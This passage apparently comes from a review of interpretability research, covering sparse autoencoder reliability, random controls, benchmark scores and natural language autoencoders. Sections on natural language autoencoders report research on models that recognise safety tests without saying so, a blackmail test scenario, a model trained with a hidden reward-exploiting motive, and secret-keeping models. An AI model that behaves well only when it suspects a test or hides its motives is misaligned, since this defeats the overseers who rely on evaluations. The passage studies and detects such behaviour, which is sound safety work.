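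The modified autoencoder from Nelson and colleagues, which worked well on artificial data but not on Pythia-160M, combines three changes to TopK. It allows negative strengths, so a dictionary doesn't need separate entries for opposite directions. It adds a penalty that keeps entries likely to be used together nearly at right angles, and it uses an encoder that refines the code in several steps. The table shows results for Pythia-160M as the changes are added one at a time. The last column gives the number of entries active in both runs as a share of those active in either.

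| Version | Reconstruction error | Similarity of matched entries | Overlap of active entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Negative strengths allowed | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| With the multistep encoder as well | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

Allowing negative strengths brought most of the improvement. The full version had the lowest reconstruction error but the least agreement between runs, so better reconstruction does not indicate a more reproducible dictionary. Nelson and colleagues attribute this disagreement to the training process, which apparently fails to find the same solution each time, rather than to a limit of the encoder. On DINOv2, the version with the penalty but the ordinary encoder had the highest overlap, 0.585 compared with 0.519 for standard TopK.

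Gerasimov and colleagues selected for stability more directly. They pooled the entries from several GPT-2 dictionaries, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the entries most likely to reappear across runs. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary dictionary, while one built from the least reproducible entries did much worse. Stability therefore improved with little loss in explained variance, but only because they chose entries that many runs had already found. The further training also made some entries less reproducible, which they take as a sign that less stable directions can still help with reconstruction.

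## Do sparse dictionaries beat random controls?

Nobody has a list of the features that a language model uses, so researchers cannot check a dictionary against one and rely on indirect scores instead. If those scores measure what an autoencoder has learned about a model, they should drop sharply when either the dictionary or the model is random.

### How researchers score a dictionary

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used four common scores. The first is explained variance:

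1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̂ is the reconstruction of the activation x, and x̄ is the average activation. If the average squared distance between activations and x̄ is 10 and the average squared reconstruction error is 1.5, the explained variance is 0.85.

The second score tests whether a short description can capture what a feature responds to. A language model processes up to 15 passages that activate the feature most strongly and describes what they have in common, for example "sentiment terms". A second model uses the description to predict which of 100 passages activate the feature. Fifty do, and the other 50 are random passages that don't. The score is the share of correct predictions, so random guessing would average 0.5.

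A description that is too broad can easily pass this test. The "animal" entry in the previous section missed every dog. Few of the 50 random passages would mention a dog, so the description "animals" could still score almost perfectly.

The third score, sparse probing, measures how well one entry separates texts that have some property from texts that don't. The researcher picks the entry whose average strength differs most between the two groups, then trains a classifier on that entry alone. Random guessing would again score 0.5. A variant uses the best five entries.

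The fourth score comes from editing. The autoencoder encodes the token "Paris", and a trained mask replaces some of the strengths in the code with those for "Tokyo". If the edit works, the model places Paris in Japan but still says that people in Paris speak French. The score is the average of how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit with no effect would score about 0.5.

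### Autoencoders for untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, kept the autoencoder's training as usual and randomised the language model. They trained TopK autoencoders on five versions of the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters:

- the ordinary trained model;
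- a model with random weights, drawn to have the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens at the input and output);
- the model as it was before training began;
- a noise control, which is the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of every input token, so that the same word never looks the same twice.

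They then scored descriptions of 100 features per autoencoder. In their version of the test, the second model is given passages with certain tokens marked and predicts whether the feature is active on those tokens. The noise control scored near chance, as expected. But the three random models scored about as well as the trained one in many settings, especially at the larger sizes. The trained and random models were also much closer to each other in explained variance than either was to the noise control.

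The features themselves were different. In one random model, a feature responded to the token "lat", which occurs in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov. Another responded to "small". Features like these are easy to describe because naming the token is enough.

Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of a feature's activation over tokens. The entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over all tokens, where p is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on a given token, measured on the passages that activate the feature most. It is 0 if the feature responds to a single token and 3 if it responds equally to eight.

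In the trained models, entropy rose with depth, so features in later layers depended less on particular tokens. In the random models, entropy was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. The noise control had high entropy throughout because its tokens have no consistent vectors, so high entropy alone does not show that a feature is abstract. The trained model differed from the controls in having a group of features that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

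A random network can produce describable features because it doesn't destroy the structure of its input. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z is sparse. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same sparse code with a different dictionary. Real networks also have nonlinear steps, but Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that random networks with such steps can make their input look sparser. They leave open whether preserving sparsity or increasing it matters more in language models. An autoencoder's features may therefore reflect the text that went into a model rather than anything the model learned.

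A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that other interpretability researchers accepted these results but attributed them partly to how the descriptions are written and tested. That explanation fits how easily a single-token feature passes the test.

Other experiments did separate trained models from random ones. Heap and colleagues cite work by Bricken and colleagues (2023), in which description scores clearly distinguished a trained one-layer language model from a random one. The random versions of the smallest Pythia models also scored relatively low, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues reply that text is already sparse in a meaningful way, because a rare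 word often corresponds to a rare concept, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. A random language model therefore has an advantage that a random chess model lacks.

### 3,200 known features

Korznikov and colleagues began with artificial data, where they could count the features an autoencoder found. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. The autoencoders had 3,200 entries and an L0 of 20, matching the data.

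When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200, counting a feature as recovered if some dictionary entry had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size, also recovered almost none. Yet these three autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK succeeded because its strict limit on the number of active entries for every input allows fewer alternative solutions.

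They then made some features much more common than others, as in real text. The most common appeared in about one activation in 16, and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four autoencoders now explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. A researcher could not have used explained variance to tell which dictionary was better.

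The features in this experiment occurred independently, which is unrealistic. On a second artificial data set with hierarchies and correlations, explained variance was highest for the best dictionary but overstated how good the others were. With 100 active entries, the average similarity between a true feature and its nearest entry was 0.83 for TopK and between 0.38 and 0.50 for the other three. Those three still explained 84–89% of the variance.

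### Freezing half of the autoencoder

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues built three controls, each with a part that training cannot freely change:

- *Frozen decoder*: the dictionary's directions stay random, and only the encoder learns.
- *Soft-frozen decoder*: the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- *Frozen encoder*: the directions that determine when an entry is active stay random, while the activation thresholds and the dictionary learn.

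The soft-frozen control came from an observation about ordinary training. After 5% of the training steps, one autoencoder explained 80% of the variance, although most of its entries had hardly moved from their random starting directions. By the end of training, it explained 86%.

The table gives average scores over three training runs for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 entries and an L0 of 160.

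| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one entry | Probing, five entries | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The fully trained version scored 0.90 on descriptions, and the soft-frozen version scored 0.88. Some control features even looked abstract, with descriptions such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

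Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the controls match trained autoencoders holds only if we compare the trained version with whichever control does best on each score. No single control in the table matches the trained version on every score. Across two autoencoder designs and three model layers, the trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on single-entry probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three runs of each version, some of the gaps that weren't significant may also be real.

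The controls are also less random than they sound. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability that a soft-frozen entry can point exactly along a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But the entry can still get quite close. If r is the random starting direction and f is a feature at right angles to it, the direction 0.8r + 0.6f satisfies the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature, compared with typically about 0.02 for two unrelated directions in this space.

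Tightening the constraint to 0.95 lowers the highest possible similarity to about 0.31. Explained variance then fell from 0.785 to 0.691, while single-entry probing fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and editing from 0.728 to 0.681. This supports the claim that the probing and editing scores depend little on the dictionary's exact directions.

The frozen decoder is a weak control for descriptions and probing, because both scores depend only on when an entry is active, and the encoder can still learn that. The frozen encoder is a better test, and training made more of a difference there. With the encoder frozen, single-entry probing fell from 0.721 to 0.638, and only about 30% of entries had a description score above 0.7.

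Another problem is that in a later layer of Gemma-2-2B and in Llama 3 8B, every version's editing score was between 0.48 and 0.53, about what an edit with no effect would get. One control scored 0.485 on editing even though it explained none of the variance and was at chance on probing. In those two settings, the near-tie between trained and frozen versions probably means that neither could edit the model's facts.

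### What a fully random autoencoder scores

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran a harsher control on a public autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B. In one version, all the weights were random, and the threshold was chosen to keep the same number of entries active. Another kept the trained encoder but shuffled the dictionary, so that each entry had a different entry's direction.

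| Autoencoder | Probing, five entries | Descriptions | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled dictionary | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Fully random | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

The trained autoencoder beat the fully random one on these scores and on three others, so training has a measurable effect. But the random version's probing score of 0.744 is far above 0.5, and without a control a researcher could mistake it for a weak but meaningful result. Shuffling left the probing and description scores unchanged, which confirms that neither score tests the dictionary's directions. A researcher who wants to use those directions to change a model's behaviour needs other evidence that they are right.

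Chanin also checked scores against artificial data with known features. Probing scores tracked a dictionary's similarity to the true features reasonably well, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 depending on the task and the number of entries. But they didn't help distinguish among good dictionaries. With 16 entries, accuracy on simple tasks was above 0.99 for almost every trained autoencoder, although the autoencoders' average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

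Another score did much worse. It measures how well switching off a few dictionary entries removes an unwanted association from a classifier, such as one between profession and gender. On this score, a perfect dictionary, built from the true features, ranked below 11 of the 35 trained ones. For some autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, the score also fell as training went on.

High scores therefore do not show that a dictionary contains a model's real features, though the features may still be meaningful. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves. They recommend training the three controls alongside any new design and reporting the difference in each score.

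### Simple methods often work better

A dictionary's usefulness would also be evidence in its favor. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review two large comparisons from 2025 in which simple methods did better than dictionaries.

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. They trained one classifier on Gemma-2-9B's activations and another on the autoencoder's codes for the same activations. The codes gave no advantage, even when labels were scarce, noisy or unbalanced. Peng and colleagues point out that a code computed from an activation can't contain more information than the activation, and the reconstruction usually loses some.

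Wu and colleagues built AxBench, a benchmark with 500 concepts. Four simple methods, including prompting a model and logistic regression on activations, detected the concepts better than the autoencoder. AxBench also tests steering, which means making a model include a concept in its answers. A judge model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is 0 if any of them is 0. Prompting and fine-tuning both beat steering with the autoencoder.

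After these results, Smith and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team would deprioritize research on sparse autoencoders. According to Chanin, the team's own tests on a safety-related detection task had produced similar findings.

Part of the failure at steering may come from choosing the wrong features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features to the tags, such as "baseball", that users give their posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums. They kept the features whose activity best predicted a tag and tuned the steering strength for each one, whereas Wu and colleagues had used one strength for all. On several forums, steering with these features came close to the AxBench result for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, though prompting still worked better.

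The comparison is imperfect because prompting also scored higher with the new labels, which suggests that the concepts were easier. But the gap between steering and prompting nearly disappeared on the rating for including the concept, so the chosen features caused what their labels described. The autoencoder had found usable directions without labels, but Jørgensen and Hansen needed labels to pick them out.

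### Finding concepts nobody thought to look for

Peng and colleagues argue that these comparisons test dictionaries on the wrong tasks. In detection and steering, the researcher names the concept in advance, and many methods work well once the concept is named. A dictionary is more useful when the researcher does not know beforehand which concept is relevant and wants to find it, even if the concept itself is familiar.

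One of their examples is a study by Movva and colleagues of what makes people click on news headlines. The method has three steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines.
2. Select the features that predict how many clicks a headline gets.
3. Have a language model describe those features, and treat each description as a hypothesis.

This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or asking a language model directly, and human raters judged them more helpful. Movva and colleagues applied a similar method to people's ratings of chatbot answers and found that raters often preferred toxic answers and tended to mark down answers that stressed environmental sustainability.

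In another example, Lindsey and colleagues used a closely related sparse method to study how a model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, a feature for "rabbit" was active, and the line ended in that word. The model had apparently planned the rhyme in advance, and further interventions confirmed this. The researchers also found that when the model added 36 and 59, one active feature stood for a final digit of 5 and another for sums of roughly 40 plus 50. A researcher would probably not have thought to test for either feature.

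The random controls cast less doubt on using dictionaries to suggest hypotheses. If a feature suggests that headlines about protests get more clicks, researchers can label the headlines for that concept and test the idea without the autoencoder. A feature that misses half the relevant headlines would make a poor detector, but it can still suggest a correct hypothesis. The test needs new data because, as Korznikov and colleagues note about probing, some of a dictionary's tens of thousands of entries will match almost any pattern by chance.

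But testing the suggestions can't reveal what the dictionary left out. In *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of notes to a comic song about interpretability, one of AxBench's creators argues that the promise of free discovery is misleading, because a dictionary has a fixed number of entries while the number of possible concepts may be infinite. Nobody has shown that training reliably finds the most important concepts. If a concept is missing from the dictionary, the model may lack it or the autoencoder may have failed to find it. The only way to investigate with this method is to change the settings and train again.

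According to the same notes, the method may not be fully unsupervised. Researchers who don't see the features they expect adjust the set-up until those features appear. Choosing training data to suit a task has a similar effect. Movva and colleagues also used a kind of label, because they selected features by number of clicks.

Cost is a further objection. According to the notes, reproducing Google DeepMind's public collection of autoencoders would cost an estimated $210,000 to $350,000 in training compute alone, and training thousands or even millions of small supervised classifiers can be cheaper than training one large autoencoder. But those classifiers help only researchers who already know which concepts to label.

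## Can ordinary language serve as the constraint?

A dictionary feature needs a name before anyone can use it, and the name can be wrong. Natural language autoencoders avoid this step by using text as the code. One language model describes an activation in English, and a second has to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the method in May 2026, and Sviatoslav Chalnev independently developed a very similar one at about the same time. They hope that a text with enough information to rebuild an activation will also describe what the activation represents.

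### From activation to text and back

The method uses three copies of the same model. The target model stays unchanged and supplies the activations, usually from a layer about two thirds of the way through. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with instructions to describe a vector, and the activation h is inserted where the model would normally read a token. It writes an explanation z of fewer than 500 tokens. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one that produced h. It reads z and computes an estimate of h, written AR(z).

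Training reduces the average squared distance between the activation and the estimate:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The average covers many activations and the explanations the verbalizer writes for them. The researchers first scale every activation to length 1, so an explanation only has to convey the activation's direction.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with z as the input and h as the target. The verbalizer can't learn this way because it picks its words by random sampling, so it uses reinforcement learning. It writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes the ones with below-average error more likely. If four explanations have errors of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, training raises the probability of the last, lowers that of the first and leaves the other two roughly unchanged.

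### What keeps the text readable

This loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The two models could end up using nonsense strings that only they can decode. In some early experiments, the text became garbled while the explained variance rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent this with a warm start and a penalty.

For the warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text that break off at a random point and, for each one, lists the four or five features that would be most useful to a language model for predicting what comes next. The verbalizer then learns to produce Claude's list from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. Claude never sees the activation, so its list is a guess based on the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

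The penalty applies during reinforcement learning. As the blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* explains, the verbalizer's reward uses the logarithm of the error, so the full objective is

reward = −log ‖h − AR(z)‖² − β × KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the verbalizer's next-word probabilities have moved from those it had after the warm start. It is zero if they have not moved, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

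The readability therefore comes from Claude's summaries and from the penalty for moving away from them. The models get no labels for what an activation represents, but the summaries still shape the result. For example, their style of short paragraphs with bold headings lasted through all later training.

The warm start alone gives an explained variance of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. For Google's Gemma-3-27B, the increase from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

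Readable text could still contain a hidden code, for instance in the choice of synonyms. To check this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, reordered their points and translated them into French. Explained variance fell only slightly. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) had another model reword explanations for Qwen2.5-7B. The typical rewording moved the reconstruction only 2% as far as swapping in the explanation of a different activation did. The reconstructor therefore seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words, but the explanations could still be false.

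### Editing an explanation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the previous section's rhyming test on Claude Opus 4.6. In the original test, a model had apparently planned to end a line with "rabbit". The explanation at the end of "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" mentioned a rabbit several times, along with invented phrases such as "Wearing my white jacket".

To find out whether the model used this plan, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the explanation. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation at the line break. With a strong enough change, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time. Some of the other endings made little sense, such as "that of a mouse in a house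 of a cat".

Adding a direction for "mouse" might make a model more likely to write "mouse", whatever it had planned. Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed the explanations to say that even numbers were penalised and applied the difference as before. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and a random change had less effect.

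Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captured the model's belief about the reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives a weaker reading. The change may have worked like an extra instruction in the prompt, so the activation need not be a belief to influence the answer. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

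The most convincing case came from a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the explanations referred to Russian well before the reply, and even before the user mentioned vodka. Across five such conversations, each with a different language, the explanations repeatedly mentioned the language the model was about to use and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

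The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This confirmed a specific prediction with evidence that did not depend on the autoencoder, though it does not prove that the examples caused the fault.

### Evaluation awareness

A safety test is weak evidence of a model's normal behaviour if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and expressed no suspicion, but an explanation of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

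To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took explanations at 50 random tokens in each transcript. They counted a transcript as showing awareness of a test if a grading model found a clear reference to testing in at least one explanation. Anthropic reports a rate of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1% for ordinary Claude.ai conversations. Of 16 evaluations, 10 had a rate above 5%, and in 7 of those the model never said that it suspected a test.

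These percentages depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If each token's explanation had an independent 0.5% chance of mentioning testing, sampling 50 tokens per transcript would flag about 22% of transcripts, and sampling 10 would flag only about 5%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only for comparisons. The measure also misses cases. In the blackmail test, the model openly stated its suspicion in more transcripts than the measure flagged.

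To check the measure, the researchers changed things that should affect whether the model suspects it is being tested. Adding a direction for evaluation awareness to the activations raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure. They also had Claude make the prompts of eleven evaluations more realistic, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone in a lab. The measure stayed the same or fell in all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

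Šekrst and Geld object that a representation of artificial wording or of a benchmark's format would respond in the same way. The objection applies especially to SWE-bench, where some explanations name the benchmark. A model can recognise a familiar type of problem without suspecting that anyone is testing its honesty. The experiments still show that the explanations respond to something that distinguishes tests from normal use, often when the model's own words give no sign of it.

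### An auditing benchmark

Anthropic also tested whether the explanations help an AI agent find the hidden motive of a model deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its reward system. Agents with a natural language autoencoder succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the model's training data. Agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools such as sparse autoencoders.

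The autoencoder's training text did not mention the motive, but the verbalizer and reconstructor started as copies of the misaligned model, so they had already learned about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since an auditor could also start from copies of any suspect model.

The choice of layer mattered too. Autoencoders trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model described some of its odd habits but not the motive behind them. The successful ones used a layer just before the midpoint, where earlier research had located the relevant feature. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not have this information. Agents that could search the pretraining text did well without the autoencoder, and adding it brought no benefit.

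### Invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims in the Opus 4.6 explanations against the text the model had been reading. Claims about themes were plausible 64% of the time, compared with 28% for claims about named entities and 24% for claims about details. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation got the subject right but named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore look for themes and repetition and give little weight to single details. This advice is based only on claims about the text, because they had nothing to check claims about the model's reasoning against.

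The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even though deleting a true claim from an explanation worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one did. This difference was noisy.

Denamganaï's experiments suggest why. The loss measures how well an explanation rebuilds one activation, without comparing it with a false alternative. Denamganaï made that comparison by using the reconstructor to test which of two explanations gave a reconstruction closer to the real activation. The original explanation was closer than explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But it was closer than copies of itself with one claim changed, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", only 60% of the time, which could be chance (the 95% confidence interval was 47% to 73%). Changing one claim increased the angle between the reconstruction and the real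 activation by an average of only 0.06 degrees, compared with 24 degrees for using another conversation's explanation.

This test covered only 35 conversations and one small model. It also treated the original explanations as true, though many of their details were probably false. Even a good judge would have no basis for choosing between two false details, so the 60% may understate how well the reconstructor distinguishes true claims from false ones.

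Šekrst and Geld describe the underlying problem as a difference between identifying a model's internal state and explaining it. When a model works out the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it first represents Texas. "The Lone Star State" and "the state where Dallas is" both identify Texas, but only the second shows how the model reached its answer. If both phrases rebuilt the activation equally well, training would not favor the more informative one.

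False details can help reconstruction. The forum post *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* describes an autoencoder for Qwen 3.6-27B in which about 90% of the names, numbers and quotations it produced had no support in the text. Replacing these details with others of the same kind lowered explained variance by 0.22, while rewriting the topics and style lowered it by only 0.07. The reconstructor had apparently learned to get information from particular names, even when they were wrong.

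The post then added a reward for names and numbers that occur in the original text. The share found there rose from 12% to 42%, while explained variance stayed at about 0.42. Explanations can therefore become more accurate without making reconstruction worse, but the original objective did not reward accuracy. The new reward counts only exact matches, so the verbalizer could also earn it by copying.

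*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tried a broader reward, with Claude judging whether the claims were accurate. Using this reward throughout training led to fewer false claims but made the explanations vague. Using it only for the last 50 steps improved accuracy with much less vagueness.

### Starting from false text

If the explanations are readable because of Claude's summaries, those summaries may also determine the claims in the explanations. Michael Zhang and Alex Turner tested this in 2026 on Qwen2.5-7B, in an experiment that Denamganaï also discusses. They varied the text Claude wrote for the warm start and kept the rest of the training the same.

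They first added a sentence from the Roman senator Cato to every summary: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably ended its explanations with it. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely in fewer than 100 of about 780 steps.

Next they asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into the content of the summaries, so that it would be harder to remove. For instance, Claude compared a list of shops to Carthage's merchant networks. After 100 steps, 9% of explanations still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps 0.6% did. At the end there were 2 mentions in 1,000 explanations, one of which referred to Carthage College, and neither was praise.

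Zhang and Turner limited explanations to 150 tokens, so words that do not help identify the activation take up space other words could use. These two experiments show that training can remove content from the starting text if it is useless for reconstruction, even though the penalty favours keeping it.

Then they asked Claude to identify the important features of each text and write something related but false. For an advertisement for a Latin American textile workshop, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages, but it usually quoted the last word of a text correctly. To measure plausibility, they had another Claude model split the explanations of 1,000 new texts into separate claims and judge each claim against the corresponding text.

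| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance when the reconstructor reads Claude's summaries | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Explained variance after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning almost closed the gap in reconstruction but corrected very few of the false claims. It also made the ordinary version less accurate than it was after the warm start. The starting text therefore had a lasting effect on whether the claims were true, but explained variance barely reflected this effect.

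One possible reason is that a small part of the explanation accounts for most of the explained variance. The last paragraph describes the final token, which even the false summaries usually quoted correctly. When Zhang and Turner used only the last paragraphs of ordinary summaries for the warm start, explained variance still reached 0.67.

The false claims may also have followed a pattern. If explanations use "Portugal" whenever the text is about Latin America, the reconstructor can learn to treat "Portugal" as meaning Latin America. This resembles the rotation problem in independent component analysis, because swapping the meanings of two words leaves the loss unchanged as long as both models make the same swap. The penalty then favours whichever meanings were learned in the warm start, including false ones.

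The experiment used a small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as Anthropic had used for the same model. A larger model with more data might correct more of the false claims. Even the ordinary version was much less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, although the two can't be compared exactly because the texts and judges differed. Yet its explained variance was higher (0.70 compared with 0.61), which is another reason not to treat explained variance as a measure of truth.

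### Do the explanations add anything to the text?

An auditor can usually read the text the model was processing, so an explanation that only summarises it adds little. Denamganaï cites Audrey Anurin's finding that one model's reconstructor can use explanations written by another model's verbalizer. Switching verbalizers reduced performance by the equivalent of 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. This suggests that much of what the explanations convey summarises the input and is not specific to one model's processing.

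Bazzani and Mossing looked for information that a model represents but does not report well when asked. They used blog posts, old books and English essays, and asked Qwen3-8B for the blogger's age group, the period of the book or the essay writer's native language. The model saw either the text or explanations of a few activations from it. For almost all of the 32 wordings of the question, it answered more accurately from the explanations. The method can bring out information that a direct question misses, at least in small models. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the explanations can add less.

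Other researchers tested models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalizers to twelve such models. The explanations contained the word at 14% to 27% of positions. The verbalizers can't have copied the word, since it never appears in the text, but they might have guessed it from the hints. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) instead gave the verbalizer the difference between the activations of a secret-keeping model and those of the original. This recovered the word for most models.

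More training can make explanations less useful. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, scores on every test rose sharply during the first 100 steps. After that, the explanations became worse at revealing a book's period and at describing how the model might have solved a maths problem, even as reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that later training replaces information an auditor would want with information that helps more with reconstruction.

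They also built an improved version that reads activations from many layers and from earlier tokens, and used the accuracy reward at the end of training. It did better on most tests, but not at detecting whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. The explanations may already contain all the information the activations hold about this. Knowing whether a hint caused an answer requires knowing what the model would have answered without it, and the activations from a single run may hold little information about that.

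## When does an assumption supply the answer?

All the methods so far rest on assumptions, but that alone is no reason to distrust them. Infinitely many patterns fit any finite set of activations, so nobody can draw a conclusion without assuming something about what to look for.

Dropping an assumption can even make a result less informative. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a common test of whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher chooses a map from parts of an activation to steps of the algorithm, then replaces a part with its value from another input and counts how often the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Researchers usually allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak conditions, any network fits any algorithm if the maps can be arbitrarily complex. In one experiment,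 such maps got a perfect score on language models with random weights. The score is therefore informative only if the researcher restricts the maps, but the usual restriction may be wrong because some features are probably not linear.

### A criterion

An assumption supplies the answer if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The result would have been much the same if the model had represented something else.
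- The researcher made choices with the answer in mind, and those choices did the selecting.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give an extreme example of a result that doesn't depend on the model. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led a classifier to its decision. An edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines, produces very similar pictures. Given a photo of a bird, it traces the bird's outline, which looks like a sensible explanation of the classifier's decision even though the edge detector never uses the classifier and would trace the same lines whichever classifier was being explained.

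A researcher can also supply the answer by using labels to select a result. Suppose someone scores 10,000 random directions against the correct answers and keeps the best one. They used the answers to choose that direction, so its score is no evidence that anyone could have found it without those answers. This holds even though the result depends on the model, since a different model would have given a different direction.

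### Where information gets in

A search whose objective contains no labels can still receive information about the answer in other ways. The table gives one case for each.

| Choice | Case |
|---|---|
| Inputs and their balance | Burns and colleagues used the correct answers to balance their datasets |
| Prompt | Asking for literal answers that avoid myths made the probes of Farquhar and colleagues more accurate |
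| Layer | Canavan and colleagues used the layer where CCS did best on ordinary maths problems |
| Objective and its settings | Fry and colleagues used labels to set the balance between the two parts of their loss |
| Starting point | Natural language autoencoders that started from false summaries kept making false claims |
| Choice among runs | Keeping the best round would have raised accuracy from 35.6% to 45.9% for Qiu and colleagues, but finding that round takes the correct answers |
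| Sign | Burns and colleagues used test labels to decide which side was "true" |
| Name | A low-loss probe that someone might have called a truth probe mostly detected the word "not" |

These choices differ in how much they rely on labels. Keeping the run with the lowest loss uses none. Choosing a layer on one labelled dataset and testing on another adds some supervision but doesn't inflate the test score. Using the labels of the test questions to choose adds supervision and also inflates the score.

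Some choices that look like routine preparation rely on assumptions. Laurito and colleagues point out that when researchers subtract averages in CCS to remove the effect of the endings, they tacitly assume that the most prominent difference left is knowledge.

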